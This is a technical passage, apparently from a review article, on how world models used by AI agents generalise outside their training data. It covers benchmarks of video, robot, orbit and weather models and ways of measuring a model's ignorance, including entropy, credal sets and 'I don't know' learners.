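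Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error of the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. They also prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals about the next state even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

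*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to partially observed environments. Partial observation can limit how much we can learn about an environment from an agent's policy. If all states look the same to the agent, the optimal policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it.

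These results concern new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues explain that handling new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. An agent with accurate transition probabilities for oil and shine together can plan well without knowing which causes the other. It will need to know this when the environment changes, for example when someone polishes the floor and makes it shine without oil.

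The theorem also does not make agents competent where they lack data, such as on oil after training only on dry floor.

### Sparse mechanisms

Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a data set need not cover every combination of familiar states and actions. Let each state variable z_k have its own transition rule, or *mechanism*, which depends on only a few inputs u_k from the full list of state variables and actions:

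z_k′ = T_k(u_k).

A new overall combination of values is harmless if, for every variable, the relevant inputs u_k stay within the support they had in training. If each learned mechanism T̂_k has an error of at most ε_k on that support, the error in the whole predicted next state is at most √(Σ ε_k²). For ten variables with an error of at most 0.01 each, this bound is about 0.03.

A model can need far less data when each variable's next value depends on only a few variables. If there are ten variables with ten possible values each, and each next value depends on only three of them, the mechanism that determines each variable has 1,000 input combinations instead of ten billion. A single transition also provides an example for all ten mechanisms.

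In the block-pushing task Push-T, the agent's next position depends only on its own position and movement as long as it touches nothing. Expert runs with the block in many places may together cover every pairing of agent position and movement, but not every pairing with every block position. If they do, a model that ignores the block during free movement can predict the agent's next position in the missing combinations.

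The cart that always moved at constant speed does not satisfy the condition, because its record lacks the pair "1 m/s and no push". A stronger assumption can fill such gaps if the pushes have varied a little. If speed and push have separate effects that simply add up, v′ = f(v) + g(u), three recorded combinations determine a fourth:

| Speed (m/s) | Push | Next speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
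| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Both assumptions hold less well when objects touch. A freely moving pusher on a table has two position coordinates and two movement coordinates, so dividing each into ten intervals gives 10,000 combinations. When the pusher touches a block, the result also depends on the block's two position coordinates and its angle, which raises the number to ten million. The effect of a movement is no longer a separate term, because the same movement may push the block, turn it or miss it. The rules also change abruptly between free motion, contact and grasping. Nam and colleagues therefore allow a separate mechanism for each of these regimes, but the model must then infer the current regime correctly. In their tests, contact tasks were much harder for models than free movement, even when the models received the true state.

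The condition also assumes that training has identified the right mechanisms rather than a shortcut, such as the expert's habit of moving towards the block. Because ε_k is the largest error anywhere in the support, it can be large even when the average training error is low.

In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) try to learn where an environment's causal rules change. Their example is a door that opens when pushed unless it is locked. A single causal graph can't represent both cases, so their model learns several graphs and assigns each state to one of them. They prove that interventions determine a graph if, for every link between two variables, at least one intervention changes exactly one of the two. Their agent also earns a reward for visiting states where the links are uncertain.

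In a simulated chemistry task, the method predicted 63 per cent of outcomes correctly in out-of-distribution states with two noisy variables, compared with 58 per cent for the best competing method and 31 per cent for a plain network. The 5-point lead over the best competitor is small compared with the reported spreads of 14 and 10 points. Without checks by intervention, the method's accuracy fell to 48 per cent. But removing those checks made almost no difference in another version of the task, so their benefit seems to depend on how the variables are connected.

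### Diverse environments and adaptation on the spot

A designer who cannot collect data on the oil can train the model on many other tracks. Suppose the training data come from a thousand tracks, each with its own friction factor k between 0 and 1, and the model receives recent observations as input. It can learn that the tracks differ only in k and that k can be calculated from one coasting step. If the cart slows from 1 to 0.9 m/s, k must be 0.9, and the model correctly predicts, without any change to its weights, that the cart will coast another 9 m.

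One step is less informative when the data are noisy. If gusts can change the speed by up to 0.1 m/s either way, the same observation fits any k from 0.8 to 1. A cart starting at 1 m/s might coast for as little as 5 m or almost indefinitely, and the model needs more steps to narrow down k.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, describe two ways for a world model to adapt like this. In *environment recognition*, its weights store a model p̂_e of each training environment e, and the recent context C serves only to identify the current one. For a current situation and action q, the prediction of the next observation o′ is

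p̂(o′ | q, C) = Σ p̂(e | q, C) p̂_e(o′ | q), with the sum running over the training environments.

In *environment learning*, the network estimates the transitions directly from the context, much as a table of frequencies does.

Recognition works well if the new environment closely resembles one from training. Otherwise its error bound includes the mismatch with the closest training environment, and a longer context does not reduce that mismatch. The error bound for environment learning shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps in the context, so it approaches zero even in an unfamiliar environment.

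However, the guarantee for environment learning requires a very long context. With ten fully visible states, two actions and a failure probability of 5 per cent, it applies only from about 11,800 steps, and even then allows a total-variation error of 0.48, where 1 is the maximum. It also assumes that the context covers all state-action pairs evenly. The cart needed only one step because training on many floors had already established the form of the rule.

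Wang and colleagues tested adaptation on cart-poles, in which a moving cart balances an upright pole. They varied gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length. The training sets were similar in size (96,000 to 128,000 runs of 200 steps) but came from between 1 and 8,000 environments. Models trained on one or four environments did not adapt to new ones. The model trained on 8,000 environments from a wide range did best on new ones, though it needed more than ten steps of context to overtake the model trained on four. A model trained on 8,000 environments from a narrow range did only about as well as one trained on 16 from the wide range. Longer training could also worsen generalisation, since an early version of the four-environment model generalised better than the final one.

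The same pattern appeared in simulated mazes. One model trained on 32,000 mazes and another on 128, each using the same total number of images. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of predicted images in decibels, where an increase of 3 decibels means roughly half the squared error.

| Training mazes | Tested on | After 1 step of context | After 10,000 steps of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | New mazes | 16.4 | 24.7 |
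| 128 | New mazes | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 32,000 | Training mazes | 16.8 | 25.1 |
| 128 | Training mazes | 18.5 | 26.0 |

The model with more varied training did worse at first in new mazes but much better after a long context. Run length also mattered, since a model trained on 32,000 mazes in runs of only 100 steps reached 20.3 decibels in new mazes.

These tests are evidence of adaptation within a family of environments. The new mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, and the cart-poles differed in four known quantities. Diverse training therefore widens the training regime to the whole family, but generalising outside that family remains a problem. For example, a cart model trained on floors with different friction may not make useful predictions on a sloping floor.

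### Collecting data from the new region

The most direct remedy is to collect data where the model lacks it. How much data is needed depends on what the designer is willing to assume. Suppose the designer wants correct predictions on the oil for ten speeds and ten pushes, and there is no noise.

| Assumption about the oil | Transitions needed on the oil |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Speed and push have separate effects that add up | 19, suitably chosen |
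| v′ = kv + u, with k unknown | 1 |
| Same friction as on dry floor | 0, but the predictions are wrong |

The second row follows from the ten unknown values of f plus the ten of g, minus one because adding a constant to f and subtracting it from g leaves their sum unchanged.

Designers first have to find the gaps in the training data. Nam and colleagues point out that it can be hard to judge whether a data set covers the relevant states and actions, especially when the states an agent can reach are unknown. Mixing data from several behaviour policies helps but does not guarantee coverage. Even a known gap may be hard to fill if the model has to learn from a fixed data set.

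Collecting the data can also be dangerous. If the track ends at 15 m, a cart that crosses the 8-metre mark at 1 m/s will run off the end, although the dry-floor model predicts that it will stop at 10 m. A cautious designer would let it cross at 0.1 m/s. It would then coast only 1 m on the oil, and the designer could still measure k as 0.9. But using this value to predict a faster cart's motion assumes that friction on oil follows the same rule at both speeds, and the designer can't confirm that from the slow run.

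## How well do current world models generalise?

Current world models often handle new combinations of familiar things, at least where objects do not touch. They usually fail when a quantity falls outside its training range. Most of the evidence comes from small models, because experimenters need to know what is in the training data to test generalisation properly, and outsiders rarely know this for the largest video models.

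### New goals with familiar states and actions

Nam and colleagues' AnyGoal benchmark tests a mild kind of shift. A model trains on expert runs of one of four base tasks and must then handle a new goal without retraining. In TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms through a narrow gap. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose. In Insert-Peg, an arm inserts a peg into a slot, and in Cube, a robot hand picks up and places a cube. Four of the eight variants require only free movement, and the other four require contact with an object.

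Nam and colleagues compared each quantity in the variants, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, with its values in training and found that none was new on its own. They required at least 99 per cent of a quantity's values in the variant to lie within the training range (except for angles that wrap around), and at least 95 per cent to be more typical than the rarest 1 per cent of training values.

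They then tested five models that work from images and three predictors that receive the simulator's true state. With each one, the agent planned using the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds. The agent had 50 steps to reach the goal, a state that a recorded run had reached 25 steps after the start. It carried out all 25 planned actions before planning again, so nothing corrected the model's errors in between.

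The table compares three of the models. One is a transformer that receives the true state, and the other two, LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model, learn from images. The error ratio is the true-state transformer's squared error when predicting five steps ahead on the variant, divided by the same error on the base task.

| Variant (base task) | Contact needed | Error ratio, true state | Planning success, true state (base → variant, %) | LeWorldModel (%) | Sensorimotor World Model (%) |
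|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route (TwoRoom) | No | 0.05 | 100 → 100 | 89 → 81 | 100 → 100 |
| Avoid-T (Push-T) | No | 1.2 | 93 → 100 | 85 → 27 | 85 → 85 |
| Avoid-Peg (Insert-Peg) | No | 1.5 | 74 → 92 | 27 → 28 | 70 → 74 |
| Cube-Hop (Cube) | No | 14 | 30 → 95 | 31 → 7 | 73 → 75 |
| Anti-goal (Push-T) | Yes | 52 | 93 → 81 | 85 → 57 | 85 → 51 |
| Extract-Peg (Insert-Peg) | Yes | 54 | 74 → 17 | 27 → 6 | 70 → 24 |
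| Stack-T (Push-T) | Yes | 476 | 93 → 71 | 85 → 46 | 85 → 32 |
| Cube-Diagonal (Cube) | Yes | 940 | 30 → 19 | 31 → 27 | 73 → 52 |

With the true state, planning held up in all four free-space variants and got worse in all four contact variants. Some results probably improved because the goals were easier. In Avoid-T the agent only has to reach a corner without touching the block, so the rise from 93 to 100 per cent does not mean the model predicts better there.

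The error ratios also need careful interpretation because they depend on the model's error on the base task. On Cube-Diagonal, the transformer's error rose from 0.000056 to about 0.053. A small generative predictor's error on the same variant fell to 58 per cent of its base value, but that base value was already 0.052, so the predictor had never learned the original task as accurately as the transformer had.

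Cube-Hop is another exception. The error of both true-state transformers rose by factors of 14 and 30, even though the hand moves freely. But their planning success also rose, from 30 to 95 per cent and from 21 to 58 per cent. Nam and colleagues suggest that a planner can succeed with a rather inaccurate model in free-space tasks because many routes lead to the goal, while contact tasks leave fewer workable sequences of actions.

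In models that work from images, the encoder may also fail on new combinations of familiar positions, because these can produce images unlike any in training. This could explain why LeWorldModel fell to 27 per cent on Avoid-T while the true-state transformer reached 100 per cent. It cannot be the whole explanation, because planning also got worse in TR-Route, where only the agent's position changes and every image looks familiar. There, the planning success of DriftWorld, a generative model, dropped from 90 to 73 per cent even though its error fell to 1 per cent of its base value.

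The Sensorimotor World Model followed the same pattern as the true-state transformer, with no losses in free space but large ones in contact. It is also trained to infer the action taken between two successive codes, so the codes have to preserve the effects of actions. This seems to help with free movement, although one model is weak evidence.

All of these tests run in simulators and use models trained on expert data. Some variants may also do more than recombine familiar elements. In Cube-Diagonal, the gripper holds the cube by opposite edges, which Nam and colleagues call a novel contact regime. Even if the positions of the hand and the cube are each familiar, their relative position can be new, and then the sparse-mechanism condition for safe recombination does not hold.

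### Models that ignore the action

A model trained on expert data can learn to ignore the action, as with the cart that the pusher always held at constant speed. A planner that uses such a model to compare 300 first actions gets the same predicted next state for all of them, so it has no basis for choosing. If actions make any difference, the model must be wrong about some recombinations, because its prediction doesn't change with the action.

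Real experts vary their actions somewhat, so trained models may ignore them only in part. To measure this, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, swapped the recorded action a for each action a′ in a fixed set A, and averaged the change in the model's internal representation φ:

S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖.

In the cart example, the score detects that a model ignores the push. At 1 m/s the pusher always used u = 0.5. Swapping in pushes of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives true next speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s, which differ by 1, 0.5 and 0 from the speed under the original push. The true rule's sensitivity, measured on the predicted speed, is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. The model that learned v′ = v predicts 1 m/s for all three pushes, so it scores 0.

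Nam and colleagues used sets of nine actions, all within the range of the training data. Sensitivity was lower in states where the expert had little choice given the goal, such as when approaching the block in Push-T or the gap in TwoRoom.

The test needs no new data from the environment, so a designer can run it on any model that takes actions. But a low score does not prove that a prediction is wrong. An agent pressed against a wall stays where it is under several actions, so even a perfect model would have low sensitivity there. Comparing the score with the simulator's sensitivity would distinguish such cases from model errors. The results also do not show how much of the loss in planning success comes from ignored actions.

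### New combinations and new speeds in video

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested video models on familiar conditions, new combinations and new ranges. It used synthetic videos of simple coloured shapes whose motion followed exact laws. The three tasks showed a ball moving at constant velocity, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a parabola. The models saw the first three frames, which are enough to determine the velocity, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds in the generated video and compared them with the true speeds.

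Kang and colleagues trained each model from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Within the training range, increasing model size and data together worked very well. For a ball moving at constant velocity, the error fell from 0.022 for a model with 22 million parameters trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for one with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos. That is close to the 0.010 error of the measuring program alone.

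The task is very simple, since the ball only has to keep moving the same distance in each frame. For ball sizes and speeds outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error inside that range. More data did not reliably reduce the error. A model with 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos respectively. An even larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

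The models' mistakes suggest that they generalise by imitating the closest training example instead of applying a rule, which Kang and colleagues call "case-based" generalisation. When the training data contained fast balls moving in both directions, a model given a slow ball sometimes made it reverse after the first frames. Kang and colleagues also tested which features determine closeness and found that colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape. For example, a model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball.

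Results were better for new combinations of objects. In a second simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four objects chosen from eight types, which allows 70 selections. Kang and colleagues kept 10 of these for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the generated test videos physically implausible when the model was trained on 600,000 videos covering 6 selections, but 10 per cent when it was trained on 6 million videos covering 60 selections.

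Kang and colleagues attribute this improvement to scaling the data, but the number of selections grew along with the number of videos, so wider coverage may account for much of it. The test also became easier in a sense, because with 60 selections in training, every test selection shared three of its four objects with at least 7 training selections. Each selection has 16 such neighbours, and at most 9 of them can be among the other test selections.

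The models were small compared with commercial video generators and had not been pretrained on natural video. A large pretrained model might extrapolate better in these tasks, but it would be hard to tell whether it had extrapolated or had been trained on similar motion.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's force

A model can also predict well in new situations of a familiar kind without learning the mechanism behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. The transformer learned to predict the positions that followed accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

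Kepler could also predict orbits, using the geometry of ellipses. Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the force between two masses at a distance r, and it applies to many problems besides orbits. To test whether the transformer had learned anything similar, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. If its orbit predictions already depended on masses and distances as Newton's law does, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this task.

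The force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of outputs, to find the law behind the predictions. The formulas did not resemble Newton's law and differed from one subset of the data to another.

The model may have failed this test partly because it lacked information about planetary masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so training on paths alone does little to make a model represent it. The missing information explains less well why the formula changed between slices.

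Vafa and colleagues also developed a test, the *inductive bias probe*, that does not depend on a single quantity such as force. It applies the model to many small artificial data sets in which the output depends only on the true state, then examines how the model extends each one to new inputs. The model should give the same output for inputs that lead to the same state, and usually different outputs for inputs that lead to different states. For example, on a row of numbered places, "right, left, right" and "right" both lead from place 1 to place 2, so a model that tracks position should give them the same output.

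According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Chang reported that models had a fairly good bias towards the true state when this row had two or three places, but they did worse on more complicated lattices. In the board game Othello, the models tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the arrangement of the board. A model needs only the legal moves to predict the next move in a game record.

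*From Kepler to Newton*, a later paper on the orbit problem, reports that a transformer began to infer gravitational forces when it was trained with three modest assumptions, none of which is about gravity. The training required nearby locations to have similar representations, made predictions stable under small errors in the observations, and gave recent events more weight than earlier ones. Transformers can therefore avoid the failure that Vafa and colleagues found, but accurate orbit prediction alone was not enough to avoid it.

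This matters little if an agent only needs to predict orbits like those in training, but it does matter if the agent uses the model to answer a new question, or if conditions change so that the old regularity no longer holds.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather models are environment models without an agent, and they can be used to test extrapolation on real data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet, a neural weather model, after removing all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from its training data, then tested it on storms of category 5, the strongest class. It could not forecast them accurately, so it had not learned from weaker storms how the strongest ones develop.

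Other versions of the model were trained with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin. They had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This is encouraging because the inputs implicitly reveal the region, so a model could have learned separate rules for each one. As in the video study, the models handled something familiar in a new setting better than something beyond the range of their training data. The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather.

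### Large world models

The best evidence for broad generalisation comes from models trained on far more varied data, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a robot version of the model controlled real arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. With images as goals and no further training, the arms picked up and placed objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. However, the robot data in training came from the same type of arm, and the paper reports that the model is sensitive to camera position. Longer tasks also remained difficult.

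Interactive video models cover a much wider range of scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4, generates a world from a text prompt and lets a user explore it in real time (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported that the agent could perform only a restricted range of actions, that the model had difficulty with several independent agents in one scene, and that it did not reproduce real places with full accuracy. The first limit matters most for planning, because a planner needs correct predictions for every action the agent can take.

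Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* that large video models learn about gravity, collisions and the persistence of hidden objects without explicit instruction. But they point out that the prompt makes such successes hard to interpret. A model that shows an apple falling may have inferred what happens to an unsupported apple, or it may have followed a prompt that described the fall. Most of these models also keep no compact record of the scene's state and rely instead on the sequence of past frames, which becomes computationally demanding in long videos.

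Zidan and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that generated objects usually fall and liquids usually flow, but that nothing in the models enforces physical laws. A generated video can therefore break those laws at any time.

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, October 2026) independently tested 13 open-source video diffusion models on 1,232 real videos, each played forwards and backwards. The test avoids prompts that give away the outcome and does not involve judging generated videos. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from corrupted videos, and their denoising error tends to be larger on videos to which they assign lower probability. A model that has learned which way events run should therefore have a larger error on the reversed version.

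The share of videos for which this holds is the Reverse Surprise Index, with 50 per cent as chance. A model could do well on it by recognising typical camera or body movements, without any grasp of cause and effect. Xie and colleagues therefore computed a second score,

CCI = RSI(causal videos) − RSI(other videos).

A video of a hammer breaking a vase counts as causal, while one of a car driving along a road does not. If a model prefers the forward version for 70 per cent of causal videos and 60 per cent of others, its CCI is the difference, 10 percentage points.

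Several models beat chance on the direction of time, though some scored below 50 per cent, and several had a positive CCI. People scored highest overall on both measures. Among the models, the Wan and CogVideo families had the best CCI scores. LTX-Video and Hunyuan-Video did well on the direction of time but poorly on the CCI, so a good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other.

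These results do not directly measure generalisation outside the training data, because the videos came from existing public collections and some models may have trained on the same footage or on very similar scenes. Xie and colleagues suggest that most models did well on human actions because such videos are abundant online. The test also excludes closed models such as Genie 4, and it does not involve an agent's actions, so it cannot establish how well a model predicts their effects.

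*Apple-$\pi$* (2026), another benchmark, tests video models on physical laws one at a time and in sequence. The models did worse when several laws applied in turn, for example when the speed and direction from one event were the starting point for the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same. Again, the results do not show whether the models did worse because the scenes were new to them or familiar but harder.

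### What has scale improved?

Scale has clearly improved prediction within the training regime, and probably also the handling of new combinations. Across the 13 models in the YoCausal test, the ranking by causal understanding agreed fairly well with the ranking by number of parameters (Kendall's τ = 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). It agreed less well with the ranking by release date (τ = 0.46) and very little with the ranking by how attractive the videos looked (τ = 0.10). Newer models tend to be larger and to have different architectures and data, so 13 models are too few to separate these influences.

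*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training a video model needs to make correct predictions in a task with exact answers. The model starts from a solved 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube and a list of nine turns, then generates a video of the turns. The camera shows only three of the six faces, so the model has to keep track of stickers that leave the view and later return. There are about 46 billion possible lists, and no model trained on more than 8 million videos, so nearly every test list was new. However, the test lists combined familiar turns and came from the same distribution as the training lists.

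Guo and colleagues trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters and counted a frame as correct only if all 12 visible stickers were right. The largest model reached 83.7 per cent accuracy. With about a thirtieth of that compute, it reached only 0.3 per cent, while a model with 70 million parameters reached 44.6 per cent. Larger models were thus more accurate only after long training. For a model of fixed size, the gains from extra data shrank. Increasing the number of training videos from 5 million to 8 million improved the accuracy of a model with 120 million parameters only from 48.1 to 49.3 per cent.

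Models with a lower loss did not always produce more correct frames. After 1.5 million videos, the largest model had a lower loss on held-out videos than the 70-million-parameter model, but only 3.7 per cent of its frames were correct, compared with 41 per cent for the smaller model. The models learned to draw a convincing cube long before they learned where the stickers belonged, so a person judging by eye could easily have overrated them.

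The main difficulty was keeping track of the hidden state while generating images, rather than learning the rules of the cube. A transformer with only 2.8 million parameters, trained on sticker colours instead of video, got every visible sticker right throughout 93 per cent of 20-turn sequences when it predicted step by step. Showing all six faces also made the video task much easier. When Guo and colleagues added the true sticker colours to the training of a video model with 20 million parameters, its share of correct frames rose from 31 to 67 per cent with the same number of videos. A simulator can supply such labels for every frame, but ordinary video does not record what the camera could not see.

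## What does it mean for a model to quantify its ignorance?

Current world models fail mostly outside their training range, where their output can look as convincing as it does inside that range. Many designers therefore want a model not only to predict accurately but also to estimate its ignorance about each prediction, so that the agent can stop, slow down or collect data when that ignorance is high.

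The case for quantifying ignorance is that a planner will propose actions the data do not cover, and predicting their outcomes correctly depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. Recognising an unfamiliar situation seems to need weaker assumptions, because it only requires comparing the situation with the data. A model that reports where it is ignorant therefore looks easier to build than one that is right everywhere.

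The claim about planners holds for any agent that searches for something better than the recorded behaviour, but not for one that only repeats it. The claim about assumptions follows from the underdetermination argument.

Checking whether a state is new is a doubtful way to recognise where a model's predictions will be wrong. The cart's record ends at 6 m, so comparing positions flags both 7 m and 9 m as new, but the one-floor model is right at 7 m and wrong at 9 m. If someone spills oil at 3 m after the recording, the prediction there is wrong even though the state looks familiar. A robot arm with 21 variables almost never returns to exactly a recorded state, so the designer also has to decide which differences matter.

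### The entropy of a distribution over models

The most common measure of ignorance starts from a probability distribution over models. In the Bayesian version, this distribution is the posterior, which weights each model by its prior probability and its fit to the data. Designers often approximate the posterior with an ensemble of separately trained networks.

For a prediction with a few possible outcomes, the usual measure of uncertainty is the Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for two equally likely ones. Let p_θ be the prediction of model θ, and p̄ the weighted average of all the models' predictions. Then

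- total uncertainty = H(p̄),
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of H(p_θ) over the models,
- epistemic uncertainty = the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose that two equally weighted models predict whether the cart's wheel will slip.

| Slip probability, model A | Slip probability, model B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
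| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average prediction is 50-50 in every row, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. The epistemic term separates the two because it equals the expected information from the outcome about which model is right. If both models predict 50-50, the outcome favours neither, so the term is zero.

For continuous quantities, variance can replace entropy. At 9 m and 1 m/s, the one-floor model predicts a next speed of 0.5 m/s and the two-floor model predicts 0.9 m/s. With equal weights, the variance between these predictions is 0.04, and gusts of 0.1 m/s add an aleatoric variance of 0.01. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) derive both variance and entropy by defining uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from the best action under its own beliefs. Squared error gives variance,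 and logarithmic loss gives entropy.

The measured uncertainty depends on how much probability the learner gives each model. A learner that keeps every cart model that fits the data, and gives 41 per cent probability to a change of floor ahead, has 0.98 bits of epistemic uncertainty about that change. A learner that keeps only the simplest model from the same data has none.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is collected where the unknown affects the outcome. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a hidden fair bit that determines the outcome at one location but has no effect at another, where all the training data is collected. Uncertainty about the first location stays at exactly 1 bit however large the training set grows, but a single observation there removes it. Similarly, if the floor past the 8-metre mark is equally likely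 to be dry or oily, a million runs on the first 6 metres leave the full bit of uncertainty about it.

In a noisier version, the outcome matches the hidden bit 90 per cent of the time. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits (last row of the table), and again no amount of ordinary training data reduces it. Ten observations at the right location reduce it to below 0.01 bits. If a small fraction η of the ordinary data comes from that location, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

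Young concludes that two common conventions contradict each other. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, but the entropy formula also includes uncertainty that such data can never remove. Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data would reduce from ignorance that only data from a different source would reduce. The distinction is useful to a designer because a single number for epistemic uncertainty does not show which kind of data to collect.

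### Sets of probabilities

A distribution over models requires a weight for every model, but the data do not determine these weights outside the training regime. *Imprecise probability* does not require them. The designer represents ignorance by a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, and reports the lowest and highest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to an event.

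*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on such methods, illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a player who must choose between roulette wheels without knowing how each one works. For a wheel the player has watched for years, the probability of red might lie between 0.48 and 0.49. For an unknown wheel, it could be anything from 0 to 1, even though a single best guess might be the same for both wheels.

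For simple counts, the *imprecise Dirichlet model* gives an explicit interval. If an event has occurred m times in n trials, its probability lies between

m/(n + s) and (m + s)/(n + s),

where s is a constant that the designer chooses, often 1 or 2. With s = 2, the interval for a jammed wheel runs from 0 to 1 before the first push, and from 0 to 0.7 per cent after 300 pushes without a jam.

For pushes on the oil, the interval depends on how the designer groups the data. If oil is a separate case, it has no trials and its interval still runs from 0 to 1. If all pushes are grouped together, the oil gets the same narrow interval as the dry floor. Separating more cases guards against false confidence, but an interval from 0 to 1 is of little use to a planner.

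### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

In a third approach, the learner gives either an accurate answer or none, instead of a numerical measure of its uncertainty. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced this framework, usually called KWIK, in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) to make explicit what exploration algorithms such as R-MAX need from a learner.

The learner is given a class of functions, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. An adversary picks the true function from the class and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it observes the output, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must not exceed δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound, so the learner cannot meet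 the accuracy requirement by never predicting.

An example in the paper shows how such a learner can predict the answer correctly for an input it has never seen. An agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a network in which the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. It has observed a cost of 3 for a road with features (1, 1, 1) and 1 for a road with features (1, 0, 0). A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, although the agent has never used it. These observations don't determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), so the learner answers "I don't know" and the agent has a reason to try that road.

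A standard learner might instead settle on the weights (1, 1, 1), which also fit the data. It would then estimate the alternatives at 14, keep using a route that costs 13, and never discover that one alternative costs 12.

If the class is finite and there is no noise, the learner can keep every function that fits the data and predict only when they all agree. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one function, so a class of N functions produces at most N − 1 such answers.

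The accuracy guarantee requires the true function to be in the learner's hypothesis class. Suppose a learner assumes v′ = kv + u with the same k along the whole track. It outputs "I don't know" for the first moving cart, calculates k = 0.5 and never outputs "I don't know" again. All its predictions for a moving cart on the oil are therefore wrong. A learner that allows a different k for each metre of track outputs "I don't know" once per metre, including on the oil, and is accurate after that.

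A learner that must never make a mistake may also have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose that a machine fails at exactly one setting of its 20 on-off switches. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" 1,048,575 times before it can be sure which setting fails. If one mistake is allowed, a learner never has to say "I don't know", because it can predict "no failure" for every setting it has not yet seen and be wrong at most once. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes this exponential worst case and calls the demand for certainty excessively strong. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners that may make a few mistakes.

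### How assumptions determine the measured ignorance

Gaussian processes have a reputation for reporting high uncertainty far from their data, but what counts as far is an assumption. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, such as the friction factor at each position on the track. Its *kernel* specifies how strongly the values at two positions correlate. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the *length scale*. After one noise-free observation, the fraction of the prior variance that remains at distance d is

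1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

Suppose a designer measures the friction factor at 6 m and uses the model to predict it just past the 8-metre mark. With a length scale of 1 m, 98 per cent of the prior variance remains there, compared with only 4 per cent for a length scale of 10 m. If the prior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, both length scales give a prediction of 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.04 respectively. The true value of 0.9 is two standard deviations from the first prediction and ten from the second.

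Fitting the length scale to the record makes this problem worse. Friction is constant over the recorded 6 m, so the longest length scale fits best, and the model's predicted variance stays low far beyond the data. For a fixed kernel, the variance also depends only on where the designer took measurements, not on what the measurements were. An unexpected result on the oil would therefore not raise the variance for the floor further on.

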